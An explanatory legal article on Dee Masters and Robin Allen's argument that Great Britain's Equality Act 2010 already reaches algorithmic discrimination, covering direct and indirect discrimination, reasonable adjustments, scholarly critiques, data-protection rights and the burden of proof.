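# Dee Masters on Algorithmic Discrimination and the Equality Act 2010

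## Who Dee Masters is, and the claim that the Equality Act already covers software

Dee Masters is a London barrister who specialises in employment law, discrimination law and the law of artificial intelligence. She joined the Bar in 2004 and since 2016 has headed the employment group at her chambers, Cloisters, an association of self-employed barristers. Her Cloisters profile, *Dee Masters*, lists equal pay litigation going back to 2006, for both employers and employees, and several appeals in which Robin Allen KC, a senior barrister at Cloisters, led her. One of them was *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes* (2012), in which the Supreme Court first considered direct age discrimination and how an employer may justify it.

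Since 2017 Masters and Allen have argued that the Equality Act 2010, Great Britain's main anti-discrimination law, already prohibits much of the discrimination that software produces. If they are right, someone treated unfairly by a program may have a claim today, without waiting for Parliament to pass a law on AI. According to the *Technology* page of Cloisters chambers, the two run an AI Law Consultancy through a website called the AI Law Hub, have advised government departments and a United Nations special rapporteur, and wrote a bill on AI at work that the Trades Union Congress published in April 2024. They write nearly everything on the subject together, so the views described here belong to both unless Masters alone signed the text.

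### The statutory tests

The Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics: sex, race, disability, age, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. It places duties on employers, landlords, schools, membership associations, and those who provide services to the public or exercise public functions.

Under section 13, a person discriminates directly by treating someone less favourably, because of a protected characteristic, than they treat "or would treat" others. The words "or would treat" mean that a claimant who cannot find a real person to compare herself with may point to a hypothetical one.

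Indirect discrimination, under section 19, begins with a rule that looks neutral. The claimant has to identify a "provision, criterion or practice", which lawyers shorten to PCP. A minimum height for a job would be one. Section 19 then has four elements:

- the defendant applies the PCP, or would apply it, to people who do not share the claimant's characteristic;
- the PCP puts people who do share it at a particular disadvantage by comparison;
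- it puts the claimant at that disadvantage;
- the defendant cannot show that the PCP is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The fourth element is the defence of justification, which requires a legitimate aim, a measure that is effective in achieving it, and harm that is proportionate to what the measure achieves. A university's compulsory retirement age, described in a legal study from the charity HelpAge, failed the tests of effectiveness and proportionality. The employment tribunal accepted four of the university's aims, including succession planning and fairness between generations. But it held that a policy that discriminated so plainly and widely would need to be extremely effective, and the university had no concrete evidence that it was. A business defending its use of software would likewise have to prove that the software works.

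The university could attempt a justification only because the characteristic was age. Section 13(2) allows a defendant to justify direct age discrimination, but there is no equivalent for race, sex or the other characteristics. The Act contains particular exceptions, but no general defence that the treatment served a good purpose. If a program discriminates directly by sex, it does not help the business to prove that the program is accurate, cheap or better than the clerk it replaced, though those facts may justify indirect discrimination. Whether the discrimination is direct or indirect can also affect the remedy. Where a county court finds indirect discrimination in a services case and is satisfied that the defendant did not intend it, section 119 requires the court to consider other remedies before it awards damages.

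Section 20 sets out the duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. If a provision, criterion or practice puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage compared with non-disabled people, whoever owes the duty must take reasonable steps to avoid that disadvantage. Similar requirements cover physical features and auxiliary aids. Failing to comply is a form of discrimination. Service providers owe the duty to disabled people generally, and the government's Explanatory Notes on Schedule 2 describe it as anticipatory, meaning that a provider must think about disabled customers before one of them complains.

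### Hand-written rules and learned models

An algorithm is a set of steps for carrying out a task. In traditional software, a programmer writes the steps. If the programmer writes a rule that anyone with the title "Doctor" is male, the computer will apply it every time, and anyone who can read the code can find it.

In machine learning, by contrast, the programmer supplies examples, called training data, and a procedure for finding patterns in them. The result is a model that uses facts to make a prediction, such as using a customer's shopping history to predict which products they are likely to buy next. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine how the model combines the facts, and the training procedure keeps changing them until the predictions fit the examples better. According to a plain-language guide that Allen and Masters reprinted in the Discrimination Law Association's *Briefings*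 (2018), a model may have a handful of parameters or millions, interacting in ways that nobody anticipated.

If a gym gave such a procedure ten thousand old membership records in which most of the doctors happened to be men, the model could well learn to treat "Doctor" as a sign of maleness, although nobody wrote or thought of that rule. Something similar happened in 2015, when Google Photos labelled more than 50 pictures of a black user and her friend "gorillas", though no programmer had written a rule to do so. A learned model can therefore pick up an offensive or unequal pattern from its data even when everyone who built it would have rejected that pattern.

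### The first article

Allen and Masters first set out their case in the article "Algorithms, Apps & Artificial Intelligence: The Next Frontier in Discrimination Law?". Masters's profile dates it to July 2018, but Allen and Masters's sequel, *Algorithms, apps & artificial intelligence 2*, gives November 2017 as the date of first publication. The Inner Temple Library (2018) dates the sequel to 5 July 2018, so the profile probably records a reissue of the first article alongside the second. A revised version, with material from the sequel added, appeared in *Briefings* in November 2018.

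Most of the examples come from *Technically Wrong*, Sara Wachter-Boettcher's book about careless design in consumer technology. Allen and Masters cite no judgment on any of these incidents. They offer a lawyer's reading of facts that a journalist or an annoyed customer had already made public.

The clearest example is British. In 2015 Louise Selby, a paediatrician, found that her swipe card would not let her into the women's changing room at her PureGym branch. Allen and Masters recount in *Algorithms, Apps & Artificial Intelligence* that the gym was using another company's software, which used each member's title to decide which changing room the card should open and had "Doctor" recorded as male.

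PureGym provides a service to the public, so section 29 forbids it to discriminate against its members. It treated Selby less favourably, as section 13 requires, because a male doctor with the same membership could use the room meant for his sex and she could not use the room meant for hers. She was shut out because the software sorted members by sex and its rule treated doctors as men. Allen and Masters conclude that this is direct sex discrimination. It follows that PureGym could not defend itself by saying that titles are an easy and mostly reliable guide to who is a woman.

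They move from the facts to that conclusion quickly, and a defendant would attack the last step. PureGym could reply that it applied one rule to every doctor, and that women who used the title Ms could get in. On that view, the title is a neutral criterion that happens to disadvantage women doctors, and the claim belongs under section 19. The direct reading still looks better, because the software used the title only as a sign of sex and no male doctor could have been harmed by this mistake.

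Etsy, an online marketplace, is a harder case for Allen and Masters. It sent Maggie Delano, who is a lesbian, a Valentine's Day message about gifts for "him", apparently assuming that its female customers had male partners. Allen and Masters call this arguably direct discrimination because of sexual orientation. But if Etsy sent the same words to all its female customers, it treated lesbian and heterosexual women alike, and the effect was worse for some of them, which is the usual pattern of indirect discrimination. The Supreme Court reasoned along similar lines in *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), a Northern Irish case about a bakery that refused to ice a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage. The bakery would have refused that slogan to anybody, so the court found no discrimination because of sexual orientation. The revised article kept the Etsy passage, although the same issue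 of *Briefings* reported the judgment.

The main example for indirect discrimination is Facebook's check for false names. In 2014 Facebook told Shane Creepingbear, a member of the Kiowa tribe of Oklahoma, that his name broke its rules. The PCP is the requirement that a name pass the check, and the disadvantaged group is people whose names don't fit software built around Western ones. Keeping out fake accounts would obviously be a legitimate aim, but Facebook would also have to show that the check caught them and that it could not reasonably have spared people like Creepingbear, perhaps by having a person review disputed names.

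Section 19 also requires some evidence of disadvantage to the group, and the 2017 article gives figures for only one example, running games sold through iTunes. Among the 50 leading titles with gendered characters, fewer than half offered a female character, while all but one offered a male character. A separate study of one virtual environment found that 7% of women chose a character of the opposite sex, compared with 23% of men. Allen and Masters infer that women players are disadvantaged. They left the example out of the 2018 version, but the omission matters little because being unable to find a character one likes is a weak basis for a county court claim.

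Allen and Masters illustrate reasonable adjustments with smart bathroom scales that sent their owner encouraging messages written for someone trying to lose weight. A person recovering from an eating disorder, or losing weight through a degenerative disease, would be congratulated as their health got worse. Allen and Masters suggest letting users choose their own goal. The example illustrates section 20 well because it is easy to see both the assumption built into the product and a modest step that would remove the harm.

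Somebody could have spotted the assumptions behind all these products in advance. The 2017 article discusses learned models mainly in a passage about recruitment software that scores applicants by their similarity to successful existing staff. Its claim is more tentative there: a rejected applicant "might" have a claim for indirect discrimination, "or even perhaps" for direct discrimination. The 2018 version adds one decided case, *Gibbs v Westcroft Health Centre*, in which an employer used the Bradford Factor, a formula that scores staff absence, and marked down a pregnant employee for time off with pregnancy-related illness. The employment tribunal held that applying the formula mechanically amounted to unfavourable treatment under section 18, which protects pregnancy and maternity at work. The Bradford Factor dates from the 1980s and involves no machine learning, but the case shows a tribunal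 holding an employer responsible for what a formula produced.

### Ignorance, suppliers and indemnities

PureGym did not write the software, did not know about the rule and did not intend to keep women doctors out. Allen and Masters insist that none of this affects liability, and the wording of section 13 supports them. The test is whether the treatment was because of a protected characteristic, and the defendant need not have known or intended this. There is a special rule on damages for unintended indirect discrimination, but it applies only once the claimant has won.

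They point out that the code may be a trade secret, or too complex for a buyer to see what it assumes. They advise buyers to question suppliers closely about whether they have "equality proofed" the product, and to insist on an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover the buyer's losses if the code turns out to discriminate. Even with an indemnity, the gym remains liable to the customer, so she still sues the gym. She would have little hope of suing the supplier directly, because section 112 only forbids "knowingly" helping another person to discriminate, and a supplier that had never noticed the assumption in its own code would probably escape liability.

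The sums at stake in a single case are small. Allen and Masters cite the £5,500 awarded to Doug Paulley, a disabled man who could not get on a bus. They say the financial risk comes from the number of people affected, because one faulty rule can harm every customer it is applied to, and those customers may sue as a group.

### Two statements that need correcting

Allen and Masters also write in the 2017 article that an employer can escape liability under section 109 by showing that it took all reasonable steps to prevent the discrimination, whereas "no such defence applies to service providers". The Act does not make this distinction. Section 109 makes an employer liable for what its employees do in the course of their employment, whether or not it knew or approved, and then gives it the "all reasonable steps" defence. Nothing in the section limits this to claims by workers, so a shop can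 also use the defence when a customer sues it over what an employee did. The government's Explanatory Notes to the Act give almost exactly this example, in which a shop owner whose assistant refuses to serve disabled customers may avoid liability by showing that she took all reasonable steps to stop him. The 2018 version omits the statement about service providers and says more cautiously that businesses will "normally be fixed" with the consequences of their technology.

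The correction helps PureGym less than one might expect. The defence covers steps taken to prevent an employee from doing something. When bought-in software keeps a door shut, the company itself is treating the customer less favourably, and there may be no employee whose conduct it could have prevented. Calling the supplier the gym's agent would not help either, since section 109 makes a principal liable for its agents without offering it the defence. The gym would have to argue that the employee who chose or set up the system committed the discriminatory act, and then prove that it had done everything reasonable to prevent that act. Having put careful questions to the supplier would help it prove this. But *A statutory defence for discrimination* (England, 2021), a barrister's note on the appeal decision in *Allay (UK) Limited v Gehlen*, describes the defence as rarely used and its threshold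 as high. An employer that buys recruitment software has the same difficulty, so the practical warning to employers and service providers mostly stands, although the contrast between them does not.

The other statement concerns the scales. Allen and Masters write that a choice of goals would prevent "the manufacturer" from breaching section 20, and they repeat this in 2018. But section 20 applies only where another part of the Act imposes the duty, and the parts it lists cover services and public functions, premises, work, education and associations, not manufacturing. A manufacturer owes the duty only if it is also, for instance, a service provider. Under section 31, providing a service includes providing goods, so a company that sells scales from its own website is probably covered. One that sells them wholesale to a department store probably is not, at least for the scales themselves.

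Smart scales, though, also store the owner's data and send messages for as long as the owner uses them. If the manufacturer runs that system, it is arguably providing a service to the owner, even if another company sold the scales. The anticipatory duty would then require the manufacturer to consider users with eating disorders before sending any messages.

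## How the Act applies to machine learning: indirect discrimination, direct discrimination and adjustments

Anyone with access to the code for PureGym's door could have read the rule it followed. A learned model may contain no such rule, so a claimant has to identify exactly what the employer applied to her. In *Technology Managing People*, a 2021 report for the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, Allen and Masters argue that an algorithm is a logical, rules-based process, and so can be a provision, criterion or practice (PCP) in the same way as a requirement to work full time. They think the courts would probably treat the training data as a PCP too.

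Allen and Masters acknowledge in a footnote that no case had yet decided either point, though they consider their reading consistent with the statutory code of practice from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. Four years later, in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) still knew of no reported UK decision on algorithmic discrimination comparable to a Finnish case about credit scoring, so both propositions rest on analogy.

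The use of an algorithm can plausibly be treated as a provision, criterion or practice (PCP). Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, treats it as a practice and cites three British cases. One of them, *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017), closely resembles automated hiring. The Government Legal Service made applicants sit an online multiple-choice test, and would not let a woman with Asperger's syndrome give short written answers instead. She won her claims for indirect discrimination and failure to make reasonable adjustments, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the decision. If a standard test is a PCP, a learned scoring system should be one too. Meers (2024), in *Discrimination at the interface*, extends the idea to the design of online platforms, arguing that the functions that structure and sort what users see are also PCPs.

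Training data fits the statute less well. Section 19 covers a provision, criterion or practice (PCP) that the defendant "applies" to people. An employer applies a model to its applicants, but it doesn't apply the old CVs that a supplier used to build the model, and may never have seen them. But a claimant loses little by dropping this part of the argument. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority civil servants were more likely to fail a test that they needed to pass for promotion, and the Supreme Court held that claimants need not prove why a PCP disadvantages their group. A claimant who can show that a model marks women down therefore doesn't need to prove that its training data is the cause.

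### The advert that fewer women saw

The TUC report tests the argument on two hypothetical disputes. In Case Study A, an employer advertises a job in science, technology, engineering or mathematics on a global social media platform. The platform uses algorithms to select who sees each advert, with the goal of maximising attention. The wording favours neither sex, but men see the advert 20% more often than women, and younger women are even less likely to see it.

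Allen and Masters treat the delivery algorithm as the provision, criterion or practice (PCP), and the training data as a possible second one. The platform applies the algorithm to men and women alike, which meets one of the requirements for a claim under section 19. Women suffer a particular disadvantage because they are less likely to see the job advert. The claimant is a woman who would have applied for the job but never learned of it.

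To illustrate a 20% difference, suppose that 10,000 men and 10,000 women on the platform are qualified for the job, and that the advert reaches 3,000 of the men (30%) and 2,500 of the women (25%). If one in ten of those who see the advert apply, the employer receives 300 applications from men and 250 from women.

The Act does not say how large a disadvantage has to be. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the United States, a gap is a warning sign when one group's rate is below 80% of the other's. Here the women's rate is 83% of the men's. Sargeant and Magnusson note that British courts have resisted fixed thresholds, although a small disparity is less likely to lead to a legal inquiry. A tribunal could find a particular disadvantage on these numbers, but it would not have to.

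The individual claimant also faces a problem. Of the 7,500 qualified women who missed the advert, 7,000 would have missed it even if the platform had reached women at the same rate as men, and nobody can tell which 500 missed it because of the difference in rates. The March 2021 issue of the Discrimination Law Association's *Briefings* summarises an appeal decision that may help her, *Ryan v South West Ambulance Services NHS Trust*. The individual's disadvantage must correspond to the group's, but an employer who blames the claimant for it needs evidence that her own actions caused it. A woman would have a reasonable case if she used the platform regularly, but not if she hadn't logged in for a year.

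Allen and Masters expect the defence of justification to fail. The employer and the platform would say they wanted to reach as many suitable candidates as possible. Allen and Masters reply that the employer could have used a specialist publication or website, which anyone can read regardless of sex. This is the weakest step in their analysis, because the readers of an engineering magazine may be mostly men, and plenty of qualified people will not read it at all. It would be better to ask whether the platform could have shown the advert to men and women at equal rates, even if that meant taking account of users' sex.

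Other scholars think justification will often succeed. Philipp Hacker, whose argument Kelly-Lyth sets out and disputes, says that a model with significant predictive accuracy will probably outperform any human alternative, so the employer can say that nothing less discriminatory would work as well. Kelly-Lyth replies that such a model may be accurate only at predicting managers' preferences. For example, it might favour applicants who speak slowly and play certain sports because people like that have won quick promotion at the company, when the managers who promoted them preferred men. Kelly-Lyth argues that a court could require the employer to explain why those traits matter for the job. That seems right, since an employer that can't explain this has not shown that its model finds good workers.

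The cause of the skew matters too. Case Study A is modelled on a field test by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, who ran a neutral job advert on Facebook in 191 countries. Allen and Masters assume that the platform's training caused the skew towards men, but Lambrecht and Tucker attributed it to the price of advertising. Many advertisers want to reach young women, so showing them an advert costs more, and an algorithm that minimises cost will show it to more men. Women who did see the advert were more likely than men to click on it, which counts against the idea that the algorithm had learned that women weren't interested.

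On that explanation, the argument about training data no longer applies to Case Study A, but the claim can still be made, because looking for the cheapest viewers is still a practice and women are still less likely to see the job. The defendants would now have to justify a way of saving money, which is harder than justifying a search for suitable candidates. *Briefings* summarises the Court of Appeal's decision in *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* as holding that cost alone cannot justify discrimination, though cost together with another factor, such as a lack of means, can be a legitimate aim. An employer with a small advertising budget might try to rely on *Heskett*, but it would still have to explain why it could not accept fewer total views in order to reach both sexes equally.

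### The applicant scored by video

In Case Study B, an employer is hiring a team for a fixed-term data entry project. It uses an online service that scores applicants' words, facial movements and other data from a video interview. A man whose disability affects his face and voice gets a low score and suspects his disability is the reason. Allen and Masters again treat the algorithm, and possibly its data, as a PCP. If it puts him at a substantial disadvantage, the employer must make reasonable adjustments. As an adjustment, they suggest an interview, in person or remotely, with someone trained in equal opportunities practice.

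This claim is stronger than the one about the advert because he does not need statistics about a group and the employer cannot rely on the defence of justification. The employer can argue only that the duty did not arise or that the step was not reasonable. Facial movement and tone of voice have little to do with data entry, so the employer would lose little except some staff time by having a person interview him. The applicant in *Brookes* succeeded after asking for a similar change.

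The employer may have another defence, which Allen and Masters do not mention in their discussion of the case. Under paragraph 20 of Schedule 8, an employer has no duty to make adjustments if it did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, that the applicant had a disability and was likely to suffer the disadvantage. Automated screening makes this defence easier to raise, because the software may reject someone before any staff have looked at the recording.

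The defence would fail if the applicant had disclosed his disability and asked for a human interview because of it. If he had said nothing, the tribunal would have to decide what a reasonable employer would have found out. The employer could have watched the recording, and section 60 allows it to ask applicants whether they need adjustments for an assessment. The employer might still say it did not know that the software penalised unusual facial movements. That would be a poor excuse after researchers had publicly criticised such tools, but it could succeed if the supplier had given the employer convincing assurances.

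A claimant can avoid Schedule 8 by claiming indirect discrimination, because section 19 does not depend on what the employer knew. Allen and Masters set out such a claim in the March 2021 *Briefings*. The employer applies the same scoring process to everyone, and the claimant has to show that it disadvantages people who share his disability. They suggest that he use academic research or find a non-disabled applicant with similar skills who scored better. They cite research from the AI Now Institute in New York, which criticised HireVue, a company that sells video interviewing software. This research is useful evidence of a risk, but a tribunal would want to know how the employer's system scored people with the claimant's disability.

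The employer can then argue that using the software was justified. Allen and Masters accept that remote recruitment during a pandemic could be a legitimate aim, but doubt that the software would be an effective way of finding good staff. AI Now found no scientific evidence of a meaningful link between facial features, tone of voice or speech patterns and competence at work, but HireVue said its models used only factors scientifically validated as predicting job performance. An employer relying on that statement would have to produce the validation study, which would need to include enough disabled people to show whether the factors predict their performance.

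### Direct discrimination and *Coll*

In another footnote to Case Study A, Allen and Masters suggest a claim for direct sex discrimination, which the defendant could not defend by showing justification. They rely on the UK Supreme Court's decision in *R (on the application of Coll) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017). Some prisoners released on licence have to live in supervised hostels called approved premises. There were 94 for men and six for women, and none of the women's hostels was in London. Ms Coll had lived in London for most of her adult life, but had to live in Bedford on her release. Some women did get a place near home, but all of them ran a much greater risk than men of having to live far away. The court held that this was less favourable treatment because of sex. Allen and Masters reason that women on the platform likewise run a greater risk than men of missing the advert.

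Whether the analogy works depends on which criterion the algorithm uses. The government argued in *Coll* that direct discrimination requires an "exact correspondence" between the disadvantaged group and the protected characteristic. Lady Hale replied that this test matters only when the defendant has used another criterion and the court must decide whether it is a proxy for the protected characteristic. In *Coll* the criterion was sex itself, because all the premises were single-sex.

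A week after the judgment, Masters (2017) explained the distinction in *Identifying direct discrimination in "proxy cases"*. Her example was an employer who requires sales staff to work full time. More women than men will be unable to do so because of childcare, but the employer would also refuse part-time hours to a man, so the claim is for indirect discrimination.

An algorithm that buys the cheapest views looks more like the full-time rule than the approved premises. If the platform puts users' recorded sex into its model, and the model shows the advert to fewer women as a result, *Coll* helps the claimant. If the model uses only prices and browsing habits, she needs those to correspond exactly to sex, which is very unlikely. She could not win on both direct and indirect discrimination, since Lady Hale also held that the same conduct cannot be both.

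Allen and Masters describe a clearer example in *Briefings*, from the Austrian public employment service, which used an algorithm to predict jobseekers' chances of finding work. The algorithm gave women a negative weight, and gave another to women with children but not to men with children. If a British authority gave a woman less help because of such a score, it would be using sex as a criterion, and the prediction's accuracy would be no defence.

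### How much bias is direct discrimination?

Allen and Masters expect indirect discrimination to be very important for AI, and the TUC report mentions the *Coll* argument only in a footnote. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) dispute this emphasis in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*. They argue that a narrow focus on indirect discrimination is legally flawed as well as undesirable, because some biases in widely used algorithms may be direct discrimination. They agree with Allen and Masters that existing law covers these systems, but would more often deny businesses the chance to justify them.

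Whether using a proxy counts as direct discrimination depends largely on how closely the proxy must match the protected characteristic. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruitment tool that, according to Reuters, had marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Everyone harmed by this was a woman, but most women had not attended either college. Masters wrote in 2017 that exact correspondence requires a 100% overlap, with all of the protected group at a disadvantage. On that test, attending a women's college is not an exact proxy for being a woman. Yet Sargeant and Magnusson list pregnancy among the exact proxies for sex that courts have recognised, although most women are not pregnant at any given time. If it is enough that everyone harmed has the protected characteristic, machine learning models could discriminate directly quite often.

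The Supreme Court has not settled how close the connection between the treatment and the protected characteristic must be. In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* it held that treatment having "something to do with" the characteristic was not enough, but thought it unwise to define how close the connection had to be. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) has since argued for treating proxies as direct discrimination under EU law. It proposes measuring how well the protected characteristic can be inferred from a variable and how heavily the model relies on that variable. This suits machine learning better than an all-or-nothing test, but a British court would have to go beyond the decided cases to adopt it.

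Krupiy (2024), in *The Need to Update the Equality Act 2010*, is much less confident than Allen and Masters that the Act can deal with machine learning. Krupiy argues that the Act rests on the assumption of a simple, direct link between a person, their protected characteristic and the way someone treats them. A model may combine thousands of data points about many people, leaving no such link. One of Krupiy's examples is shoe size. Men's feet are typically between 220 and 300 millimetres long and women's between 210 and 280, so a length of 240 does not reveal a person's sex. Krupiy concludes that someone penalised by a model for their shoe size would often struggle to bring a direct or indirect discrimination claim.

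That is probably correct for direct discrimination, but it asks too much of a claimant alleging indirect discrimination. Men's and women's heights overlap as well, but a minimum height can still put women at a particular disadvantage, and a model that penalised small feet could do the same. Krupiy also points out that a model may reject a woman with four children and accept a woman with one, which makes the decision hard to attribute to sex. But *Essop* shows that an indirect discrimination claim does not require the model to disadvantage every woman.

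Krupiy's case is stronger where the disadvantaged group has no protected characteristic in common. A model might mark down people from poor families, or a student because earlier pupils at her school got low grades. The Act does not protect social class, so the claim fails unless the model also disadvantages a protected group. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a lender that rejects an applicant for using an Android phone, which may be unfair but is not in itself unlawful. Allen and Masters can show that an algorithm is a PCP, but that does not help someone whose disadvantage is unrelated to any of the nine protected characteristics.

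People disadvantaged by a combination of characteristics are also poorly protected. Section 14 would allow a claim for direct discrimination because of two characteristics together. The problem is that the government had not brought it into force, as the Discrimination Law Association complained in 2021. Under section 14(3), claimants would not need to prove direct discrimination on each characteristic separately, though Krupiy criticises section 14 for requiring this.

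### When is a model's error unlawful?

Sargeant and Magnusson agree with Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth that British direct discrimination law is wider than its American counterpart, and that deleting sex or race from the data does not make a model lawful. They then try to state mathematically which differences in a model's results should concern a court. Suppose a bank predicts whether borrowers will default. Each borrower has some true probability of defaulting, and the model's error, ε, is its estimate minus that true probability. Sargeant and Magnusson's test, "conditional estimation parity", is:

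E[ε | protected characteristic, legitimate features] = E[ε | legitimate features]

E means the average. Legitimate features are facts that properly bear on the prediction, such as income and debts. Among people with the same legitimate features, the average error should not depend on protected characteristics. Suppose men and women with the same finances all have a 10% risk of default, but the model estimates 10% for the men and 14% for the women. The average error is zero for men and four percentage points for women, so the model fails the test. If the women's true risk were 14%, the model would pass.

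They differ here from Allen and Masters, who begin with the difference in outcomes. Sargeant and Magnusson give such a difference little legal weight until someone has asked whether it reflects a real difference between the groups. The wording of section 19 favours Allen and Masters, because the test is whether a practice puts a group at a disadvantage, and an accurate model can do that as easily as an inaccurate one. Accuracy fits more naturally under justification, where the defendant has to prove it. In a claim for direct sex discrimination, a real difference between the groups would generally not help the bank.

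Also, nobody can observe the true probability. The Finnish credit case shows how a tribunal may deal with this. Without asking applicants about their income, a bank had scored them by how common bad credit records were among people of the same sex, age, first language and area. The man who complained would have got the credit if he had been a woman. The tribunal accepted that assessing creditworthiness was a legitimate aim, but held that the bank should have looked at his own finances. It banned the practice without measuring anyone's true risk of default.

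Sargeant and Magnusson do agree with Allen and Masters that a business defending a biased model may have to consider using no algorithm at all, as well as looking for a less biased one. Writing alone in *From Estimation to Discrimination*, Sargeant (2026) is closer to Krupiy and argues that algorithmic discrimination raises new problems that current legal frameworks are ill-equipped to address. But Sargeant also finds that some unlawful discrimination in machine learning is easier to identify than scholars had supposed, if courts examine a model's design choices as well as its results.

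## The black box problem, the burden of proof and proposed reforms

Someone with a good discrimination claim may never find out she has one. In their 2021 report for the TUC, Allen and Masters conclude that equality law can "in principle" deal with discriminatory software at work, but that people can use the law effectively only "where transparency is guaranteed". They think existing law doesn't guarantee transparency, because workers have no general right to have an AI system's decisions explained.

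A claimant may lack three pieces of information. First, she may not know that anyone used software. The woman in Case Study A never saw the job advert, so she has no rejection to complain about. Workers and union representatives also told the TUC that their employers could well be using AI without their knowledge.

An applicant may know about the software but not how it produced her score, which is the black box problem in its narrow sense. Sometimes even the supplier can't explain why the model ranked one applicant below another.

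She also may not know who introduced the bias. Allen and Masters use the term "value chain" for everyone who builds, supplies, buys and uses a system. One company may write the algorithm, another gather the training data and a third sell the product to the employer, and each can blame the others.

The opacity of a model is a bigger obstacle to claims of direct discrimination than to claims of indirect discrimination. After *Essop*, a claimant alleging indirect discrimination can win without any explanation of the model if she knows that the employer used it and has the results for men and women. A direct discrimination claim depends on the criterion the model applied, so the model's inner workings matter a great deal. A right to see results by group would therefore help more claimants than a right to see the code.

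### Where a claimant could look for evidence

Allen and Masters begin with published research, such as AI Now's work on video interviews, and with litigation in other countries. Neither source gives a tribunal evidence about the system that scored the claimant, since the employer may be using a later version of the product, or the same version trained on different data.

Allen and Masters suggest that the woman in Case Study A might try to collect that evidence herself by surveying members of a specialist science or engineering organisation, though they warn that this would be very difficult. Suppose again that the advert reached 30% of qualified men and 25% of qualified women. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, she would need answers from about 1,250 men and 1,250 women, all of whom could remember whether they had seen the advert. A tribunal decides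 on the balance of probabilities and might accept weaker evidence, but a survey of 50 colleagues would have almost no value as evidence.

Pooling data is more promising, because a union or campaign group can collect far more data than one worker can. The TUC report cites AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that asked volunteers for data on what Instagram showed them. AlgorithmWatch closed the project later in 2021, saying it feared legal action from Facebook.

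That leaves litigation, in which each side has to disclose relevant documents. The claimant must bring her claim before she knows whether the evidence supports it, and Allen and Masters expect this uncertainty to put many people off. Even then, the employer may hold only a sales brochure and a contract. A tribunal can order disclosure from other people in Great Britain, but many suppliers are abroad. If a claim settles, as the courier Pa Edrissa Manjang's claim against Uber Eats did, the tribunal makes no findings that later claimants could use.

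Allen and Masters also fear that trade agreements will block access to source code, and they recommend that no agreement should protect intellectual property at the expense of workers' rights. Their main example, the UK's 2020 agreement with Japan, is less of an obstacle than they suggest. It stops either government from demanding source code as a condition of selling software, but it lets courts and regulators require the code for an investigation or a case.

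Allen and Masters call it a "major deficiency" that the Equality Act does nothing to help people identify discrimination before they bring a claim. Until Parliament abolished the procedure in 2014, section 138 allowed a person who suspected discrimination to send the employer a list of questions, and a tribunal could draw an inference from silence or an evasive answer. A rejected applicant could have asked what software had scored her and how other women had done. Restoring the procedure would be a smaller reform than most of those that Allen and Masters propose.

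### Data protection requests

Another source of evidence is the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the main law on personal data. Anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. The regulation also requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. When Allen and Masters wrote, that duty was tied to Article 22, which covered decisions "based solely on automated processing" that had legal or similarly significant effects. An employer could avoid the duty by having a recruiter take a real part in the decision.

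Even where Article 22 applied, a general description could satisfy the duty to explain. In an example from European guidance, a lender lists the kinds of information it considers, such as payment arrears and fraud records. Allen and Masters argue that this is inadequate for someone who has lost a job because of a score. They also say that the duty did not arise if the processing was necessary for an employment contract. This is doubtful, because necessity for a contract lifted Article 22's ban on automated decisions, but the decision was still automated. The guidance's own example also concerns a loan contract.

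The EU's Court of Justice has since been more generous to individuals. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit score, it held that a person is entitled to an explanation of how the company actually used her data to reach the result. British courts may take account of that ruling but do not have to follow it.

Parliament has meanwhile replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Article 22B keeps tighter restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as data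 about health or ethnicity. For other significant automated decisions, Article 22C requires an organisation to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to add detail.

This helps a disabled applicant like the man in Case Study B in one respect. If no one at the company meaningfully reviewed his score, the company has to tell him about the decision without waiting for him to ask. Article 22C does not explicitly require the information to include reasons, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has interpreted it broadly. Under its draft guidance, which Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* summarises, people should be able to understand "the specific aspects of their case that influenced" the decision. That is close to the personalised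 explanation that Allen and Masters wanted, although the guidance was still a draft when the consultation closed in May 2026.

Employers may not realise that the duty applies to them. The ICO spoke to 30 employers and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that they did not realise this. The new articles offer little to the woman who was not shown the advert. She would have to show that missing one advert affected her significantly, and even a full account of her own data would not reveal how many men had seen the advert.

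### The two stages of section 136

Section 136 of the Equality Act may help a claimant with incomplete evidence, because it divides the burden of proof into two stages. At the first stage, the tribunal asks whether there are facts from which it could decide, "in the absence of any other explanation", that the defendant broke the law. If there are, the burden shifts to the defendant at the second stage, and the defendant loses unless it shows that it did not discriminate.

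In *Royal Mail Group v Efobi* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the claimant must first prove facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination. The Employment Appeal Tribunal had read section 136 as placing no burden on the claimant at this first stage. Mr Efobi, a postman born in Nigeria who had qualifications in computing, had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 other jobs at Royal Mail, and none of the people who rejected him gave evidence. Lord Leggatt said that tribunals should use common sense when deciding whether to draw an inference from a witness's absence. Mr Efobi lost because he had not proved the necessary facts, and the employment tribunal had been entitled to draw no inference from the missing evidence.

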